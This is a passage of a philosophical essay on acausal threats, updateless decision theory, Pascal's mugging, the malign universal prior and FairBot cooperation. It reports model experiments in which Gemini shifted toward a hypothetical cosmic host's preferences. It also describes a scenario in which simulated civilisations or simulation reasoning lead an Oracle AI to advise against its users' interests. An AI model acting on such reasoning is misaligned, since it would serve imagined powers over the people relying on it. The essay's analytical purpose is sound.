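These doubts weaken the case for cosmic norms more than the worry about a single hostile power. That power only needs to meet the conditions for an acausal threat. Those conditions are still demanding, but they don't include coordinating with anyone or having moral authority, so someone who rejects the second rung has no less reason to fear such a power.

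### Testing the idea on language models

The critique's author also tried to gather evidence on the question by experimenting with language models. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) reports tests in which models wrote "constitutions" for an imagined artificial superintelligence (ASI). Six delegates with different philosophies proposed amendments to a 37-clause draft. The project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists a Kantian, a consequentialist and a delegate for the cosmic host among them. A further step combined the amendments into one document that expressed either 10 or 90 per cent credence in a host. Other models then read a constitution and chose between answers to 30 moral scenarios. One answer put human welfare first, one put reducing suffering first, and one followed the host's presumed preferences.

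The models, which were current in early 2026, reacted very differently. Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave the host's answer 18 per cent of the time. With the 90 per cent constitution it did so 35 per cent of the time, and with the 10 per cent one its rate fell by 15 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 moved by only 3 points, or about one scenario out of 30, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 moved slightly away from the host. Gemini's rate rose further, by 25 points, with a document that never mentioned aliens or simulations and told the model to choose policies as if for many similar agents. This suggests the decision theory influenced Gemini more than the cosmic language did. But the second document also left out a strict rule against severe suffering, which might explain some of the difference.

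Most of the figures come from three runs. Models wrote the constitutions and the scenarios, drawing the scenarios from science fiction, fantasy and myth, so the tests may partly measure how one model responds to another's fiction. The tests had no control using a scrambled constitution of the same length, which the author calls an obvious check. In a discussion among three models, Gemini repeatedly gave the figure as 90 per cent for a constitution that expressed "roughly ten percent credence", so the answers may not reflect a careful reading of the documents.

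Even much better tests of this kind would be weak evidence about distant minds. All these models learned from human writing, so their shared training would have explained any agreement about the host. Their disagreement is slightly more informative, because if models with so much in common respond so differently to the same argument, it seems rash to expect minds that share nothing with each other to converge. But the disagreement may only reflect the different characters that the companies trained their models to have.

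### Paying after losing the toss

If decisive evidence made a causal or evidential decision theorist certain that a power did not exist, they could forget about that power. An updateless agent might still have to take it into account, for a reason that Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) illustrates.

A perfectly honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the $100. Her choice will have no other consequences.

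Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. After the toss, paying simply costs her $100. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both causal and evidential decision theory tell her to refuse. Her payment can't cause her to win a toss she has lost, and since she knows that she has lost it, her payment isn't evidence that she won. Updateless theory tells her to pay. (If Omega were going to make the offer again and again, the causal decision theorist could pay as well, as an investment in being offered $10,000 later.)

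There is an unpublished-looking but simple way to turn this into a threat.

Suppose an agent's prior probability that a certain power exists in another universe is one half. If it exists, it does harm there that she values at −10,000, unless it predicts that she would accept a loss of 100 on learning that it does not exist. She would incur this loss by destroying something or doing something useless and burdensome, and nobody would gain from it. Now suppose she learns for certain that the power does not exist.

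| Her policy on learning that the power is absent | Loss if it exists | Loss if it is absent | Expected loss by her prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Refuse | 10,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

An updateless agent judges by her prior, under which the expected loss from paying is a hundredth of that from refusing. She may therefore pay a power that she knows to be absent, and she would do so as long as her prior probability that it was present was above about 1 per cent. With a prior of one half, she should pay even a poor predictor, provided it would predict her correctly more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

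### Reasons not to pay

Most people will feel that this is absurd, since she knows that her payment protects nobody. Defenders of paying can reply with a more symmetrical case, in which exactly one of two possible powers exists and she will find out which. Each does the harm unless she would pay on learning that the *other* one exists. She is certain to lose 100 if she would pay in either case, and 10,000 if she would refuse in either case. A causal decision theorist still refuses, because paying now has no effect on what the actual power predicted she would do in the other case. An evidential decision theorist gains a reason to pay, since paying now is evidence that she would also have paid in the other case. So the symmetrical case is a real difficulty for refusing on causal grounds, but it doesn't show that she should pay when the only power in question is absent.

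A power also has little apparent reason to make this threat. She pays only if it doesn't exist, so it never gains from her payment. To have a reason, it would need to care about what happens in possible worlds that don't contain it, as an updateless power might. The elder in Alexander's story makes a similar demand, but it expects to exist eventually and benefits from the concession once it does.

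The calculation also assumes that the power would carry out the harm if it foresaw that she would refuse. If the power makes threats only when they work, a policy of refusal may remove this threat, as it may remove others. Refusing is better if the probability that the power, if it exists, would do the harm anyway is below 0.01 when it asks for 100, or below 0.9 when it asks for 9,000.

Other possible powers may want the opposite. A reader's comment on *Counterfactual mugging* imagines "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and one of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so she should adopt the policy of paying only if p is below about 0.33. In the threat version, a power that harms people who would pay can likewise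 offset one that harms people who would refuse. She needs some reason to think the power that harms refusers is more probable, and evidence about existing powers does little to show that.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* examines where the one half in the calculation comes from. With Omega, it comes from a coin that everyone agrees is fair. But nobody tossed a coin to decide whether a distant power would exist, so the probability has to be the agent's own, from some particular moment in her life. It might be one half if she fixes it before studying any cosmology, but half of 1 per cent if she fixes it afterwards, in which case she should refuse. Updateless theory requires her to keep to her prior but doesn't specify which of her past states of opinion counts as the prior.

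An agent can also refuse to pay without being inconsistent. A comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) points out that, on a standard philosophical account, a "sophisticated" chooser predicts what she will do later and makes only plans that she will carry out. She knows she won't pay after losing the toss, so she never plans to. Wei Dai replied that, before learning how the coin had landed, such an agent would still turn herself into one that pays if she could.

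### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who maximises expected utility should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before she chooses. Let e range over the results she might see. If she looks first, she can choose the best act for each result. If she doesn't, she has to choose one act for all of them. So

Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e),

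where each maximum is taken over her acts a. The left side is the value of looking first. It can't be smaller than the right, because she could always ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. It is larger if some result would lead her to a better act.

The causal decision theorist can comply and lose 10, or refuse and suffer a harm of 1,000 if she is inside the power's domain. If her credence that she is inside it is 0.02, her best act is to comply. If she could first find out where she is without losing anything, she would comply only if she was inside, and her expected loss would be 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. The information is therefore worth 9.8 to her, almost as much as she loses by complying.

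Good's argument assumes that she will update on the evidence in the standard way and is certain that she will. Philosophers have since argued that if she is unsure how she will react, rationality can require her to turn down free evidence. The argument also assumes that looking at the evidence doesn't change the probabilities of the things she is uncertain about. This second assumption is reasonable when she is learning about the weather, but not always when other agents respond to what she knows.

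Suppose a power threatens only people who it predicts will learn enough to understand its demand. An agent who stays ignorant loses nothing. If she investigates, the power threatens her, and she gives in and loses 10. Looking for evidence made the threat happen, even though the search itself used none of her resources and she used the evidence as well as she could.

Omega's game has the same effect on an agent who isn't updateless. If Omega asks her to commit before she sees the coin, she agrees to pay and expects to gain $4,950. If she will see the coin before deciding, Omega predicts that she would refuse to pay, so she expects to gain nothing. She should therefore be willing to give up nearly $4,950 to avoid seeing the coin before she decides.

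Yudkowsky, commenting on Soto's essay, argues that updatelessness solves this problem. An updateless agent can look at any information, because she responds to it as her earlier self would have wanted. On his view, she should never have to stay ignorant unless some other agent harms its own interests to punish people for learning things.

### What updatelessness leaves unsolved

Soto accepts that an updateless agent can learn whatever she likes, but objects that she still has to decide in advance which of her future actions should depend on what she learns. This is the dilemma behind commitment races, where an agent who responds to others' commitments can be exploited and one who ignores them risks disaster. Soto thinks no general rule determines when to allow this dependence. The choice depends entirely on the agent's prior, and two updateless agents with different priors may each choose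 a sensible-looking policy and end up in conflict.

Learning everything and then deciding which facts to use would not protect her, because that decision would depend on everything she had learned, so others could exploit it in the same way. If it didn't depend on what she had learned, she would be relying on her prior again.

A frozen prior is also likely to be a poor one, because it permanently excludes whatever the agent learns later. In the threat version, she would keep losing 100 even after she had proof that her early opinion, that the power had an even chance of existing, was wrong. Soto compares this to betting everything on a single forecast. Investors who risk only part of their wealth on each bet tend to survive longer than those who always maximise their expected winnings, and agents who update may outlast updateless ones for a similar reason. He admits that agents who update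 might instead lose most of their resources to others who exploit them.

Soto disagrees with the many people who expect superintelligences to solve such problems by being much cleverer than we are. He argues that this reasoning works only for problems whose difficulty stays fixed. As a machine improves at Go, it beats humans more easily, but not copies of itself. Cleverer agents may find better ways to cooperate and to cheat, and he sees no strong reason to think cooperation will always win. He thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

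One reader went further and argued that people want something from decision theory that it can't provide, because problems with several players don't reduce to problems with one. Soto largely agreed that the obstacle is fundamental, though he thinks agents may find practical ways around much of it in the situations they face.

Another reader proposed a compromise in which an agent ignores her observations when choosing a policy but uses anything she works out by calculation. She would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubts there is a sharp line between observing and calculating, and he fears that other agents would not show the same restraint. The compromise would also have an odd result in the threat version. An agent who discovered through a telescope that the power didn't exist would still pay it, while one who worked this out by reasoning alone would refuse.

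## Whether reasoning from prior principles can remove the uncertainty

Suppose an agent has collected all the evidence she can and still doesn't know whether a distant power exists or what it would do. She may hope to settle the matter by reasoning alone. She could argue that the possible powers cancel each other out, look for the correct starting probabilities, deduce what a given power must do, or decline to assign numbers to any of these possibilities.

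### Powers that cancel out

Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, because they would give up little by believing and might gain an infinite reward. Denis Diderot replied that an imam could reason the same way. If there might be many gods, each of whom punishes the followers of the others, people can't use Pascal's argument to decide which god to worship. A similar reply seems to work for distant powers. For every power that would do harm unless an agent performed some act, there might be another that would do harm if she performed it.

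Take the causal decision theorist who would lose 10 units by complying and doesn't know whose domain she is in. Let p be her credence that she is in the domain of a power that does harm H to anyone who refuses, and r her credence that she is in the domain of one that does harm K to anyone who complies. She should comply only if

pH − rK > 10.

Two powers cancel out when credence multiplied by stake is the same for both. For example, a power that is half as likely as another but would do twice the harm cancels it out.

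If both harms are 1,000 and p is 0.02, the expected harm from refusing is 20, and she should refuse as long as r is above 0.01, so the two credences need only be roughly balanced. But if both harms are 1,000,000, the expected harm from refusing is 20,000, and she should refuse only if r is at least 0.01999. That means r can fall below p by no more than one part in two thousand. Nobody can estimate the number of hostile powers in other universes that precisely.

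There may also be reason to expect opposite threats to differ in probability. Someone who fears Roko's basilisk can say that a superintelligence has an obvious motive to punish people who didn't help to build it, whereas one that punishes people for helping seems contrived. If the second superintelligence takes ten more bits to describe, and each extra bit halves its probability, it is 1,024 times less likely than the first and offsets almost none of the first one's threat.

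However, "build it" and "don't build it" are about equally simple demands. Any imbalance must come from the motives behind them, and there are ordinary motives on both sides. A rival AI would want people not to help the first one. A power that suffers from extortion might punish those who give in to it, because they encourage more. The basilisk is also much more famous than its opposite, but its fame among people here is poor evidence about which powers exist. An exact balance would therefore be a coincidence, yet it is hard to say which way the scales tip. (Elga's indifference principle doesn't help, since the opposed powers may belong to different possible worlds.)

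### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named a related problem "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom later retold it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice its value tomorrow. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. The mugger points out that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a 2,000-fold repayment would be a good bet. Pascal answers that such a large repayment is even less likely. But the mugger can always name a larger reward, and Pascal hands over the wallet when the offer reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life.

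The mugger succeeds because a huge number can have a short description. Promising a trillion trillion days takes only a few more words than promising ten. If Pascal's credence in a promise falls only as its description gets longer, the stakes can grow much faster than the credence shrinks.

In Yudkowsky's version, the mugger claims to have powers from outside our simulated world and threatens to use them to simulate and kill an unimaginable number of people unless he gets five dollars. Unlike a disconnected power, he has turned up and said what he wants. That is very weak evidence that paying him would save anyone, but it may be enough. With 10^30 lives at stake, lowering the probability of the killing by just one part in 10^29 would save ten lives on average. Someone worried about a disconnected power has to think of the demand herself, so she has less reason to believe in it than in the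 mugger's.

One remedy is to limit utility. If the worst possible outcome has a utility of −1,000,000, it is worth losing 10 units to make that outcome less likely only if its probability falls by more than 1 in 100,000. This limit rules out most muggings, but it is unacceptable to someone who thinks that each additional victim matters as much as the last.

Robin Hanson suggested a different remedy. If one person decides the fate of N others, only one of those N + 1 people has that power, so an agent should be roughly N times less confident that she is that person. The expected harm then stops growing with N. Yudkowsky objected that this penalty would make her reject any theory on which she could affect a vast number of people, even if the evidence for it was overwhelming. This is a serious objection to using the penalty in science, but it matters less for a threat that has no evidence behind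 it.

### A prior for every hypothesis

Both problems would be easier if there were a correct set of credences to start from. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed what is now called the universal prior, which weights hypotheses by the length of the computer programs that generate them. The probability of a string of data x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x when it runs on a machine U, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. (If no program is the beginning of another, the weights can't add up to more than 1.) To predict what follows 0101, one compares M(01010) with M(01011). A program that is ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times as much weight.

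An agent could in principle compare powers that punish refusal with powers that punish compliance by adding up the weights of the programs that contain each kind. Her result would not depend on her temperament or on which threat she had heard of first.

It would depend on U, however. Suppose that on one machine the shortest program for a power that punishes refusal is 300 bits long, and the shortest for one that punishes compliance is 310. The first power is then 1,024 times as likely as the second. On another machine, whose basic instructions suit the second power better, the second power's program might be only 290 bits long while the first's is still 300. The second power would then be 1,024 times as likely as the first, so changing the machine would have altered their relative weight by a factor of 2^20, or about a million.

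The usual defence is that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translator of fixed length, and Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that different versions of the prior converge with more data. But they converge only in their predictions of what the agent will observe. If two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything in this universe and differ only about another, their relative weight never changes. The choice of machine therefore permanently affects the agent's conclusions about other universes, which the agent hoped the prior would settle.

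The universal prior is also uncomputable, since no general method can tell which programs will ever print a given string. Agents have to approximate it, but Neth argues that computable approximations do not always converge, so the two defences undermine each other. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai asks whether the need to choose a machine means that complexity is subjective. If it is, an agent's initial opinions still enter the universal prior through the choice of machine.

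### Predictions from another universe

Paul Christiano has argued that the universal prior also gives distant civilisations a way to influence whoever relies on it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument with an imaginary programming language in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The language also has a command that runs quoted text as an ordinary program. The shortest way to write almost anything in this language is to type that command the long way and put an ordinary program in the quotation marks. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts what a camera on Earth will record may work by simulating another universe whose inhabitants are predicting the camera.

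Simple rules can produce complicated worlds. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, could specify its rules, a starting pattern from which intelligent life would develop, and an instruction to read the output from a particular cell. He thinks any figure from 10 to 1,000 bytes is reasonable.

The inhabitants might discover that their physics is simple and conclude that programs like theirs have a lot of weight in the universal prior. They could then work out which cells a short program would probably read, and use those cells to display predictions of what a decision-maker in another universe will observe. As long as their predictions are accurate, their program keeps its weight while less accurate ones drop out. Then, just before an important decision, they could display a false prediction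 that leads her to do what they want. The inhabitants devise this plan while the program runs, so the program needn't contain it.

Their main competitor is an honest program that runs our universe and picks out the camera. Picking out the camera takes many bits, because the data could come from an immense number of other places, including the insides of stars. The civilisation can ignore most of those places, since it cares only about people who use the prior to make important decisions. If this saves it s bits, and its own universe and output instruction take c bits, its program has 2^(s − c) times the weight of the honest one. With c at 128, that is about 1,000 times the weight if s is 138, and about a thousandth if s is 118. So the 20 bits that a change of machine might add or remove can also determine whether the attack works.

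Xu estimates parts of the saving. Perhaps one universe in a million or a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the civilisation, which saves 20 to 30 bits, and perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough, which saves another ten. Together these savings are less than the 80 bits needed to specify even the simplest universe in his range. But he also guesses that it would take at least a megabyte to specify that someone is using a particular version of the prior for an important decision, so he thinks the savings could be much larger. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, finds it unclear which side of the comparison is larger.

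### Would the attack work?

The blogger nostalgebraist objects in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* that, strictly speaking, beings inside a computable universe can't use an uncomputable prior or simulate anyone who does. Such beings might still target people who use approximations of it. But an approximation that considers only fast programs may leave out any program that must run a whole universe before making a prediction.

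The civilisation also can't observe which cells the program reads, or how. For every program that prints 1 when a cell is on, another prints 0 when that cell is on. Xu replies that reporting a cell's state directly is simpler than reversing it, and that the inhabitants can send their message through many likely cells at once. Critics answer that if the inhabitants think they exist only because their world has been producing accurate predictions, they have a strong reason to let it keep doing so, since a false prediction might end the simulation.

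Rival civilisations may have opposite aims, so their influence might still cancel out. Xu thinks this is unlikely, because weights fall exponentially with length and the simplest civilisation may dominate. Even if a hundred civilisations had equal influence, each could try to use it with a probability of 1 per cent. There would then be about a 37 per cent chance that exactly one tried, much as in Hofstadter's telegram puzzle.

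The threat may also fade over time. A program has to specify when the civilisation interferes, and at most about a million moments have descriptions shorter than 20 bits. Each time such a moment passes without interference, the hypothesis should lose weight. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, points out that the simulators could stop each simulation after interfering and start a new one from an untouched copy, so that the simulations as a group lose no weight. Wyeth still thinks the agent should eventually learn that she is not in this kind of simulation, though perhaps only after many years.

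He lists several other conditions for the civilisation to succeed. Its universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late time may take too many bits. Its people must care a great deal about other universes, have a lot of computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals they find hard to model. The victim must also be able to reason about the civilisation. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice. Opinions differ, however. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a LessWrong index page that Abram Demski edited in February 2026, lists an essay whose title states that the prior is malign but that this is not a big deal.

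### An adversary that need not exist

If the attack works, the civilisation meets the definition of an adversary, because its aims conflict with the decision-maker's and what it displays depends on its forecast of how she will respond. It is causally disconnected from her, since nothing it displays reaches her. Her prior contains a program that generates the same display, and she changes her mind because she can't rule out that her observations come from such a program. If she knew which universe she was in, the display would make no difference to her.

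This fits the uncertainty argument almost perfectly, though oddly the civilisation doesn't have to exist, because the weight of its program depends only on the program's length. Someone who relied on the universal prior would respond in the same way even if there were no other universes, and the harm to her would then come from her own method of assigning credences.

Wyeth used to think that this could not count as an attack. If the correct prior gives a high credence to being in a simulation whose makers are about to interfere, then perhaps the agent should expect interference, just as Dr. Evil should take seriously that he may be Dup. He partly changed his mind because the universal prior does not include the assumption that its user is a physical part of the universe she is predicting. Under that prior, her data could just as well have come from a dust cloud, so the hypothesis of an interfering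 civilisation gains probability by explaining why the data come from a decision-maker. An agent who knows she must be some sort of thinking being does not need that explanation. Wyeth compares this to arguing that a person was more likely to be a rock than a conscious being, so a conscious being must have created her.

The problem doesn't depend entirely on the universal prior, however. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi imagines that humanity asks an honest AI, the Oracle, whether the President will be satisfied in ten years if the country goes to war with aliens, and whether he will be if it gives in to their demands. War is the better choice by any normal calculation. But the Oracle, like the AI in Arbital's article, concludes that it is probably in a simulation, because short simulations of Oracles facing great decisions take little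 compute. It also concludes that most simulators would favour the aliens and would show it a satisfied President only if it advised giving in. So it predicts that giving in will satisfy him, and the humans lose territory because of simulations that nobody in their universe has detected.

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is to ask for probabilities instead of expected values. Suppose the Oracle is 99.9 per cent confident that it is in a simulation, but its decision affects a million units of value outside a simulation and one unit inside. The unsimulated case then counts for 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and the simulated case for 0.999 × 1 = 0.999. An agent that cares about the total should act almost as if it were certain that it was not in a simulation. This defence works only if much more is at stake outside the simulations than in them, and Matolcsi admits that he has no good answer for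 selfish people.

### Can a better decision theory repair a bad prior?

A commenter on Wyeth's essay suggested that the problem is in decision theory, and that an agent with a policy of refusal could think it unlikely that anyone was simulating her. Another commenter replied that she needs beliefs about her situation before she can apply any decision theory, and that if those beliefs are wrong in this way, they will seem to her like facts about the world, not an attack.

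The two commenters did not settle the question, but the reply is a particular problem for updateless theories because of the frozen prior that Soto worries about. An agent who updates will discard a program once it makes a badly wrong prediction, but an updateless agent may keep making concessions to the civilisation inside that program. She can avoid this only by starting with a better prior, which is what she was trying to find.

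Vanessa Kosoy, in a review beneath Xu's essay, argues that changing the prior's details would not be enough either. In her view, an AI is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, treats hypotheses as claims about its own observations, and can work out roughly what kinds of civilisation exist. Penalising slow programs would not change any of these conditions. She thinks the most promising defence is to stop treating hypotheses as claims about the AI's own observations. Another reader doubts that an AI would have to behave so strangely. He says that people normally care about the particular people in front of them, and that no argument about cosmology would persuade him to stab his family.

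Even a good record of predictions offers limited protection, because a hostile civilisation may need only one disastrous mistake. One commenter on Wyeth's essay proposed considering only programs below some length and running time. If one of them predicts the data well, the total error of the combined predictions is at most that program's length in bits. A forecast that gives a probability of one in a thousand to what actually happens adds about ten bits of error, so a limit of 300 bits would still allow about thirty such mistakes.

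### What logic already settles

An agent might do better with a power whose decision procedure she knows. If the power is a deterministic program and she knows its input, logic already settles what it will do. She may still be uncertain, in the way that someone can be uncertain whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd. This is logical uncertainty, which no observation of the power's universe is needed to resolve. (It is awkward for standard Bayesian theory, which requires an agent to be certain of every logical truth from the start.)

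But the power may be trying to predict her too. If she simulates it, her simulation has to include its simulation of her, which includes her simulation of it, and so on, so neither can finish simulating the other.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows how two programs can escape this regress by looking for proofs. The programs play the prisoner's dilemma, and each can read the other's source code. They could easily cooperate if each were written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but such a program would defect against a copy with one extra comment. Critch studies a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches all proofs of up to k characters, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

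When two FairBots meet, they cooperate, provided that k is large enough. This is surprising because it seems that each will wait for the other and both will run out of proofs and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none of them gave both the right answer and a valid reason for it on the first attempt.

The reason is a version of Löb's theorem. The original theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p. Write □ₖp for "p has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with search limit k cooperate. Anyone who reads the code can prove that

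□ₖp(k) → p(k),

because finding such a proof is what makes FairBot cooperate. Critch's bounded theorem then implies that p(k) is true, and provable, for every k above some threshold.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let ψ(k) be the sentence "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g(k) is much smaller than k. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof that short. The system can check that proof and combine the result with ψ(k) itself to get a proof of p(k), which is still short enough for FairBot to find. FairBot would therefore cooperate, and p(k) would be true. This argument shows that if ψ(k) has a proof that short, then p(k). That is what ψ(k) states, so the argument is a proof of ψ(k). The number of characters needed to write it out for a particular k grows only about as fast as the logarithm of k. So when k is large, ψ(k) has a proof shorter than g(k) characters,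 and p(k) follows.

Critch proves that any two programs will cooperate if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and each can search far enough to find one. The programs don't need to be identical or written in the same programming language. No opponent can exploit them, because if the opponent is going to defect, there is no proof that it will cooperate (assuming that the system proves only truths), so FairBot defects as well.

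Once the programs are running, they are in the same position as the two copies in separate rooms. A causal decision theorist would again say that either program could do better by defecting. Critch replies that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates with it, so the better outcome isn't available.

But each program had to read the other's code first, and agents in separate universes can't do that. FairBot needs its opponent's code to prove that a proof of cooperation would lead the opponent to cooperate. An agent without that access can prove at most that a distant power will cooperate with her if it is a FairBot that has her code, so she still has to estimate how likely that condition is. Suppose she gives it probability c and expects the power to defect otherwise, whatever she does. If each agent gets 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating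 with a defector, her expected payoff is 2c from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she should cooperate only if c is above one half.

An exact copy is a partial exception, because an agent who knows her own code also knows her copy's. She still has to know that the other agent exists and is a copy, which she can't learn from logic alone.

She could also go through all possible programs and prove what she can about each. She would learn how every possible power would treat her, but not how much weight to give each one, so she would again need a prior. Learning this could also be dangerous, because an agent who learns what a power would do before she has committed herself may become a target for its threats.

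### Refusing to give a number

If no method yields the right credences, perhaps the agent should not have precise ones. Philosophers call her predicament cluelessness. James Lenman argued that nobody knows whether any ordinary act will do more good than harm in the long run. Someone who helps a stranger across the road delays a few drivers. They get home slightly later, which may change which children they have, and a descendant of one of those children might be a tyrant.

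Hilary Greaves thinks this example is less troubling than it looks, because not helping the stranger is just as likely to produce a tyrant, so the possibilities cancel. She contrasts it with "complex cluelessness", in which there are specific reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. A power that punishes people for turning left on Tuesdays is like the tyrant example, because there is no more reason to believe in it than in one that punishes them for turning right. Powers that practise extortion and powers that punish those who give in to it are a case of complex cluelessness. There are real arguments for expecting each, so an agent can't assume they are equally likely.

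One sign of complex cluelessness is that a small bonus doesn't settle the matter, as it would if the two sides were exactly balanced. Someone who can't weigh the arguments about extortion will probably feel just as unsure after somebody offers her one unit to refuse.

Such an agent can represent her opinion by a set of probability functions instead of just one. Suppose her credence that she is in the domain of a power that punishes refusal ranges from 0.001 to 0.05. The harm is 1,000 and complying costs 10. The expected value of refusing then ranges from −1 to −50, while complying is worth −10. Now add a power that does the same harm to those who comply, with the same range of credences, and let the two credences vary independently. Complying is then worth between −11 and −60. What she should do depends on the decision rule:

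| Rule | Only the power that punishes refusal | Both powers |
|---|---|---|
| Permit any act unless another is better on every function in the set | Either act is permissible | Either act is permissible |
| Choose the act with the best worst case | Comply (−10 against −50) | Refuse (−50 against −60) |
| Ignore any effects whose direction she is clueless about | No clear verdict, as the harm alone favours complying and the cost alone favours refusing | Refuse, as only the cost of 10 is left |

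Critics say the permissive rule leads to paralysis, though it might be more accurate to say that it permits almost anything. Suppose the agent can save a drowning child, which she values at 100. She also thinks one power might do harm of 1,000,000 if she saves the child, and another might do the same if she doesn't. With the credences above, the distant effects of saving the child range from −49,000 to +49,000. Saving the child is not better on every function, so the rule permits her to walk past.

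A recent proposal, bracketing, develops the idea of ignoring effects when one can't judge whether they are good or bad. It implies that she should save the child, which is a welcome result. One objection is that it permits neglect, since the effects she ignores may be far greater than those she considers, and she ignores them only because she can't judge their direction. A defender can answer that she has no way to take such effects into account, so ignoring them isn't careless.

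Under the worst-case rule, she should also save the child, because the worst distant harm is 50,000 either way and saving the child adds 100. But if the highest credence she allows for the power that punishes rescuers is 0.0502 instead of 0.05, the worst case is −50,100 for saving the child and −50,000 for walking past, so by the same rule she should let the child drown. The limits of her range have to match almost as exactly as the credences in the original cancellation argument, and she has even less idea how to choose them.

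This rule has defenders among those who think the limits of Bayesian reasoning call for sets of probabilities. Kosoy recommends infra-Bayesianism, which uses such sets and judges policies by their worst case. Ordinary Bayesian guarantees generally assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. An agent who is a small part of her universe can't simulate all of it, so the true hypothesis may be too complicated for her to consider in full. That is a good reason to distrust a single precise prior, but she still has to decide which probability functions to put in the set.

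Elga has objected to imprecise credences on other grounds. Suppose someone offers an agent a bet that loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, then a second bet with the payoffs swapped. Taking both guarantees her $5. If her credence in the claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the permissive rule lets her decline each bet, and so miss a certain gain. An updateless agent with the same set of probabilities can avoid this, because taking both bets is a better policy than declining both on every probability function in the set. This works only because the bets guarantee a profit whether or not the claim is true, and no policy towards powers with opposite demands has such a guarantee.
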